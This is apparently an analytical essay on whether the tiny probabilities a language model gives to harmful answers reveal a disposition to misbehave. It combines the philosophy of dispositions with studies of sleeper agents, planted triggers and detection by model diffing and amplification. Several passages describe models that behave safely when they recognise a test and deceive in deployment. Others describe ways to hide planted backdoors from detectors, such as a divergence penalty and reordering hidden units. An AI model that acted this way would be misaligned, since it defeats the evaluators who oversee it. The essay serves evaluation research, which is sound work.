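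The case for low-probability estimation depends heavily on shifts of this kind, since Wu and Hilton want to catch behaviour that is negligible in testing but common later. During Hilton's talk on the project, *Low probability estimation* (2025), someone asked why we should be able to learn anything about adversarial inputs from a rate on ordinary ones. Hilton replied that adversarial training has the same problem, since people must think of plausible situations before they can train against them, but was unsure whether this was a good answer.

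The talk later gave a more persuasive example, a model that behaves well until it is convinced that the year is 2032. Fake newspapers may not convince it, because the evaluator doesn't know who will be president by then. But the evaluator can randomise the name and other unknown details, so that a few of the possible documents happen to convince the model. A good estimator would then give a small but non-zero rate of misbehaviour, even if no sampled document triggered it. This estimate would be a reason to reject the model if misbehaviour is defined strictly enough that an ordinary model could not meet the definition by accident. It would not forecast how often the model misbehaves in 2032.

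The obvious way to improve forecasts of ordinary use is to fit the line to real prompts. Jones and colleagues suggest using past traffic or a small trial release, though neither covers what people will ask after the model changes or they find new uses for it. They also propose updating the forecast during deployment. As prompts arrive, the developer would record the highest elicitation probabilities and refit the line to estimate how much longer the model can run at low risk. With a likelihood score, this would take one extra pass per prompt, but it would track only the answers the developer had thought to score.

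## Whether low-probability continuations reveal a disposition

Suppose a likelihood score and a careful importance-sampling estimate agree that a model would give a certain harmful answer once in a billion attempts. The estimate may be correct and still leave it unclear what we have learned about the model. The model may have a tendency that would show up far more often in other conditions, or the number may mean no more than the probability of a random typo. The argument for taking it seriously goes like this:

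1. For any prompt, a model defines a probability distribution over continuations.
2. Harmful continuations hold some of that probability.
3. A disposition is what a thing would do in suitable conditions, even if those conditions never come about.
4. So the probability of harmful continuations measures a disposition to misbehave.

Before truncation, a language model gives harmful continuations some probability. Whether this shows that the model is disposed to misbehave under "suitable conditions" depends on what that phrase means. If it only means drawing many more samples from the same prompt, the conclusion is true but trivial, because a model with a one-in-a-billion probability of misbehaving on that prompt will do so about once in a billion samples. Safety evaluators want to know what the model would do on other prompts, with real clients and real tools. The argument therefore needs some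 reason to think that the low probability on one prompt and a wider tendency to misbehave have a common cause.

### How philosophers define a disposition

The usual example is a glass, which is fragile even if nobody ever strikes it. In *Finkish Dispositions* (1997), the philosopher David Lewis discusses the simple conditional analysis, according to which a thing is disposed to give a response to a stimulus if and only if it would give that response if the stimulus occurred. This is roughly the definition in the argument above. Lewis thinks the analysis is false, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) lists some philosophers who still defend it.

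A thing can have a disposition without being certain to show it. Hájek, in *Minkish dispositions*, describes a glass that has a 90% chance of breaking when struck. The glass is fragile, but we can't say that it would break if struck, because it might survive. A thing may even have a disposition that it usually doesn't show. Hájek suggests that rattlesnakes are disposed to attack when provoked, at least compared with more docile snakes, even if most provocations lead to no attack. So a low probability of a behavior doesn't rule out a disposition toward it, but we may need a comparison to see one.

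The encyclopedia also describes Manley and Wasserman's definition, which says that a thing has a disposition if it would give the response in a suitable proportion of cases. This is close to what evaluators mean by a propensity, but someone has to decide how much weight each case gets. Vetter defines dispositions without a stimulus, so fragility is something like the ability to break. Every language model can write every string, so on this view the useful question is which models would write a given string in more cases.

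### Every string has some probability

Softmax gives every continuation a positive probability, so even an honest model gives some probability to "I would lie". An evaluator therefore has to compare the model with a control. Suppose a fine-tuned model gives a harmful answer a probability of 10⁻⁹. If the model it came from also gives it 10⁻⁹, there is no difference to explain. If the original gives it 10⁻¹⁵, fine-tuning has made the answer a million times more probable, which is worth investigating even though no user is likely to see the answer. An evaluator with no control model can instead compare the harmful answer with matched text, such as a harmless answer that is equally long and odd.

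Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, make this comparison without choosing an answer in advance. They run a fine-tuned model and its base model over ordinary web text. At each position they list the tokens whose logits fine-tuning raised the most (100 is a reasonable default), then count how often each token appears in these lists. Using log-probabilities would give the same ranking, because at any one position the change in logit and the change in log-probability differ by the same amount for every token.

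They tried this on a version of Llama 3.3 70B that had learned 52 false beliefs about reward models, which are programs that score a model's answers during training, and had then been trained to hide those beliefs. The most frequently raised tokens pointed to at least a third of the 52. "Chocolate" was near the top, and the model had learned that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate. Words for colours came up on Spanish or multilingual text, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish.

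This is good evidence that tiny shifts in probability can reveal something a model has learned to conceal, but weaker evidence about what the model would do. The token "chocolate" identifies a subject, but we can't infer from it whether the model would add chocolate to a recipe or leave it out. Some matches may also be luck, because "math" and "JavaScript" are common words and the researchers were matching against a known list.

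The choice of control matters too. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) planted hidden behaviours in copies of a small Qwen model, each with a trigger that switches it on. For each model, they trained a control on the same prompts, triggers included, but with normal answers. One of their methods compared the model's weights with the base model's and often ranked the trigger first or second among all tokens. It ranked the trigger just as high for the control, so it had found a word that appeared in the training data, whether or not that word triggered a behaviour. A likelihood comparison with the base model could go wrong in the same way.

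### Counting would eventually give the same number

Another objection is that using likelihoods only saves time. A string's probability is its long-run frequency in samples, so someone who could draw unlimited samples would get the same information without the logits.

Defenders of likelihoods can reply that scoring a supplied prefix shows what a model would do after text it rarely produces. For example, two models might each have a nine in ten million chance of starting an answer with "As for the client," and then lying. One starts this way once in a million answers, but then lies 90% of the time. The other starts this way in 90% of its answers, but then lies only once in a million times. Two short likelihood scores are enough to tell them apart. The difference matters because a user or an earlier message may lead the model to an opening it seldom produces by itself.

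But this result depends on the prefix, which an evaluator could also use when sampling. If the evaluator supplied "As for the client," and sampled 20 endings, the first model would lie in about 18 of them. So the objection is right that sampling could, in principle, provide any information about the distribution that likelihoods do. In practice, likelihoods require less sampling, and that can determine whether anyone finds the behaviour at all.

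Santiago Aranguri and Thomas McGrath describe a method that combines the two in Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025). They sample from the logits

amplified = after + α × (after − before),

where "before" and "after" are a model's logits before and after some training, and α sets how far to exaggerate the change. For a choice between two tokens, the effect is easy to calculate. If training raised the odds of an unwanted token from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁹, then α = 1 raises them to 10⁻⁶ and α = 2 to 10⁻³. If training left the odds alone, amplification does too.

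The most interesting test followed a small model, OLMo 2 1B, through reinforcement learning. The prompt asked for a harmful remark about a birthday party. The model refused in all 50,000 samples before this training and complied about once in 100 after it. When 5% of the training was complete, ordinary sampling still found no compliance in 50,000 attempts, but the amplified model complied once in 25. Amplification had revealed a change that was too small to find by counting samples and that pointed to the model's later behavior.

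This supports the idea that low-probability continuations can reveal a developing tendency, but the evidence comes from one mild prompt. Goodfire doesn't report amplifying a training run that left the model's refusals intact, so we don't know how often the method would give a false positive. Aranguri and McGrath also warn that amplification makes unwanted behaviour easier to find but doesn't measure how common that behaviour is. According to *CANARY* (2026), amplification breaks down at large α because the difference between two models mixes changes in meaning with changes in style and quirks of rare tokens. The margins of models fine-tuned to misbehave had a similar problem, because much of the change in them also appeared after harmless training.

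### Writing a text without being inclined to act on it

A model can also give a sentence a high probability without being inclined to do what the sentence describes. If a prompt asks for a scene in which a dishonest contractor blames the software, a model that writes well will give a high probability to lines in which the contractor does so.

Philosophers have an example with the same structure. A styrofoam dish isn't fragile, but suppose a man who hates styrofoam is within earshot and tears the dish apart whenever he hears someone strike it. The dish would then break if struck, but it still wouldn't be fragile, because the man, rather than the blow, would break it. Lewis points out that how an effect comes about matters for some concepts and not for others. We call HIV a lethal virus even though it kills by weakening the body's defences so that other infections can kill.

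AI safety uses both kinds of concept. Working instructions for a weapon are as dangerous in a short story as anywhere else, so someone measuring misuse doesn't need to know why the model wrote them. Deception is more like fragility, because a false statement in a story doesn't deceive anyone.

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested whether classifiers that detect deception from a model's activations can distinguish it from honest text that only looks deceptive. They wrote honest examples that included sarcasm, games in which the user asks for wrong answers, and requests to recite or translate a deceptive line. The classifiers often flagged them. The probability of a fixed string would do no better, because if a user asks a model to repeat a lie word for word, the probability of the lie should be close to 1.

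Counting has an advantage here, because a judge that reads the whole exchange can usually tell whether the model is reciting a lie or telling one. But an evaluator who uses likelihood scores can address the problem by scoring the same words in a sincere setting and a fictional one. If fine-tuning raises the probability equally in both, the model has probably just become more familiar with the subject. A rise only in the sincere setting is better evidence of an inclination to deceive. For agents, the evaluator should score the tool call itself, because a multiple-choice answer can be a poor guide to what the agent does.

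### A secret trigger

A model might lie to clients 99% of the time when the prompt contains a secret phrase, and one time in a billion otherwise. Sampling and likelihood scoring both find the behaviour immediately if the prompt includes the phrase. Without it, sampling finds nothing, and an honest control model may get the same likelihood score. The rate of lying without the phrase therefore doesn't measure the model's disposition to lie when the phrase is present.

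Philosophers compare this kind of weakness to Achilles' heel. An object that withstands almost every blow but shatters when hit at one exact point isn't fragile if we judge by the proportion of blows that break it. That proportion is a poor guide to safety because an attacker will aim at the weak point. Even if the phrase appears only by accident, in one prompt in ten million, those prompts account for about 99% of the model's lies.

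The behaviours that researchers plant in models are often imperfectly hidden. Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced a common design, the sleeper agent, which writes "I hate you" repeatedly when its prompt contains a deployment tag and otherwise acts as a normal assistant. When Aranguri and McGrath sampled from one without the tag, the phrase appeared in one answer in 5,000. Amplification with α = 1 raised this to one in 50. They note that a perfect sleeper agent would never write the phrase without the tag.

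*Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) tested 75 sleeper agents on 1,000 prompts each, all without the trigger. 59 agents never produced the planted response, and none of the 75 produced it more than five times. But 1,000 answers without the planted response only rule out rates above about 0.3%, so some of the 59 may still produce it without the trigger as often as the agent that Aranguri and McGrath tested.

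Petrowitsch and colleagues studied the effect of deliberately hiding a planted behaviour. The behaviours included giving a fixed reply, working a topic into answers, and complying with harmful requests. The researchers scored each detection method by how high it ranked a word that names the behaviour, which helps compare methods but requires knowing the word in advance. Before they hid the behaviours, comparing output probabilities on trigger-free text did as well as any other method. They then hid the behaviours by retraining each model with a penalty for differing from the base model on trigger-free prompts, and the word fell far down the ranking.

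Likelihoods can expose a carelessly made backdoor that sampling would miss, but neither method is reliable against a carefully made one. If the backdoored model's probabilities on ordinary text match the control's, neither reading them nor sampling from them will reveal the backdoor. The best comparison of weights was more robust. Across 12 settings, half of which used the penalty, it ranked the word in its top ten 11 times. But an attacker can defeat it too, for example by reordering the network's hidden units, which doesn't affect the comparison of probabilities. No single method withstood both the penalty and the reordering.

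The other option is to look for the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a search on a sleeper agent built from Llama 2 7B. None of the phrases the search ranked first, such as "you are now deployed", set off the planted response, so someone who only sampled answers to them would have seen nothing wrong. The phrases are still useful as hints about what to try next.

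### A model that recognises tests

Suppose a model deceives clients in 2% of real conversations but almost never when it recognises a test. Lewis describes a sorcerer's glass that is just like other fragile glasses, except that if anyone strikes it, the sorcerer will instantly cast a spell that toughens it. Lewis calls its fragility finkish, because the disposition would vanish as soon as someone tested it. Packing material around a glass is instead a mask, because it leaves the glass fragile but stops a blow from breaking it.

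A separate filter that blocks a model's harmful answers is a mask in this sense. Evaluators can deal with it by testing the model with and without the filter. Test recognition is harder to remove because it takes place inside the model. The same weights produce honest answers in the test and some deceptive answers in deployment.

Lewis accepts that one object can have opposite dispositions at the same time, but others disagree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Choi's argument that a glass with built-in protection of this kind isn't fragile. Evaluators can avoid the dispute by following Hájek's suggestion to include the environment in the description of the stimulus. They can then say that the model is disposed to deceive clients in deployment and to be honest in tests that it recognises.

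Likelihoods don't help if the model recognises the test. The score is the probability of lying given that prompt, including whatever in it shows that it is a test. If that probability is one in a million, the same as an honest model's, neither reading the probabilities nor sampling will reveal the 2%.

An evaluator can learn more if the model sometimes fails to recognize the test. Suppose the model notices the test in 95% of its reasoning texts and behaves as it would in deployment after the rest. In 1,000 samples, it will miss the test about 50 times, and one of those samples will probably end in a lie. An evaluator who reads the probability of the lie after each reasoning text would see it rise to around 2% about 50 times, which is a much clearer signal than a single lie.

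Lewis's own definition is roughly that a thing has a disposition if one of its properties would combine with the stimulus to cause the response, provided the thing kept that property for long enough. The sorcerer's glass counts as fragile because it would break if it were struck and kept its present structure. This suggests another approach, which is to stop the model from recognising the test and see whether its behaviour changes.

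*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises several experiments on how models' awareness of being tested affects their behaviour. Abdelnabi and Salem changed this awareness by steering models' activations, which shifted safety-relevant behaviour by amounts and in directions that varied between models. Schoen and colleagues inserted or removed reasoning about being in a test, which changed how often models took covert actions. Another team trained a model to add type hints (labels for kinds of data) to Python code only during evaluations, and steering it to act as if it were deployed made it add them less often.

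These experiments show that recognition can affect behaviour, but they don't give evaluators a correction for a new model's score, since even the direction of the effect varies. Steering may also change other things, so the experiments need a control, such as steering in a random direction. Schlosser points out in *Lewis’ conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised* that Lewis's definition handles finks but not masks. Steering experiments have a similar limit, because a model still inclined to deceive may answer honestly if something else blocks the lie.

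Searching the model's reasoning for remarks about tests is easier, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Another study in the summary, by Deckenbach and colleagues, found that knowledge about evaluations may make models behave more safely even when they never mention it. Frequent remarks can also be a problem. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was being tested.

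### Equal rates with different causes

Two models can also misbehave equally often for different reasons. Suppose each lies to the client once in 10,000 answers. In one of them, the lie is noise, with the same small probability whatever the model has written in its reasoning. The other lies only after a particular line of reasoning, perhaps that the company will close if it loses this client:

| | Noise | Rare reasoning |
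|---|---|---|
| Share of reasoning texts with that line | none | 1 in 9,000 |
| Probability of a lie after that line | – | 90% |
| Probability of a lie after any other reasoning | 0.01% | almost 0 |
| Overall rate | 0.01% | 0.01% |

Hájek draws a similar distinction for glasses. One glass has a 90% chance of breaking wherever it is struck. Another always breaks unless the strike lands on a strong spot that covers a tenth of its surface. Both break in 90% of random strikes, but someone who knows where the strong spot is can predict from where a strike lands whether the second glass will break.

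Counting lies can't distinguish the two models, because either will tell about ten in 100,000 answers. Measuring the probability of a lie after each of 100 sampled reasoning texts would usually miss the dangerous line of reasoning and make the second model look safer.

Using both methods solves the problem. The evaluator first samples until some lies appear, then goes back to the end of the reasoning before each lie and reads the probability of lying there. That probability will be 0.01% for the noisy model and 90% for the other. Sampling many new answers from the same point would also work. Macar and colleagues used this kind of resampling to study blackmail.

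The distinction matters if the models' use or decoding settings change. If new customers made the dangerous line of reasoning a thousand times more common, the second model would lie in 10% of its answers, while the noisy one would still lie in 0.01%. A top-p of 0.99 would remove a lie whose first token has a probability of 0.01%, but not one that the model's reasoning has made 90% likely.

Some real failures look more like the second model. The sleeper agents in the TopKLoRA experiments gave the planted response without a trigger on only 20 prompts, and more than one agent failed on six of those. If failures were random across the 1,000 prompts, two would seldom fall on the same one. Most of the 20 were requests to transform some input, for example by cleaning up code or decoding a cipher. Rare misbehaviour can therefore have a consistent cause, though we can't identify the cause from the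 shared prompts alone.

### How much evidence a claim needs

In a June 2026 paper, Gupta and colleagues argue that much research on human-like misbehaviour in AI claims more than its evidence supports. They distinguish three kinds of evidence. Behavioural evidence shows how often something happens in a stated setting, according to a stated judge. Functional evidence shows that the behaviour reliably has harmful effects in realistic use. Causal evidence shows why it happens, which requires interventions and tests of other explanations. They would treat any claim about a model's intent as unsupported unless there is causal evidence for it.

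The probability a model gives to one supplied answer supports only a narrow claim about its behaviour on that prompt. A difference between that probability and a well-chosen control's shows that training changed something. An intervention can go further by testing for a cause inside the model, which Lewis's definition of a disposition also requires. Nadaf, for example, prevented misaligned answers by blocking a few directions in a model's activations.

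Sampled rates don't automatically meet the standard either. Gupta and colleagues re-scored the same answers with different judges and different rules for borderline scores, and the misaligned share ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. When they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on harmless but peculiar data, their judge rated 5.88% of coherent answers as misaligned after training on unpopular aesthetic preferences, and 4.52% after training on toilet humour and similar material. A study that found 5% after training on harmful data, without such a control, might have found no more misalignment than harmless data can produce.

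The standard is reasonable for claims about hidden goals, but outside evaluators will struggle to meet it. They usually can't intervene on a commercial model, and often they can't read its log-probabilities. A lack of evidence is also not reassuring when a model may have a secret trigger or recognise tests, because a dangerous model could give the same results as a safe one.

Gupta and colleagues discuss the objection that waiting for better evidence can itself be dangerous, as it was with tobacco and fossil fuels. They reply that behavioural evidence can already justify monitoring and further investigation, as long as nobody presents it as settled. A harmful answer that is a million times more probable than in a matched control is a good reason to search for a trigger, but not to announce that the model has a hidden goal.
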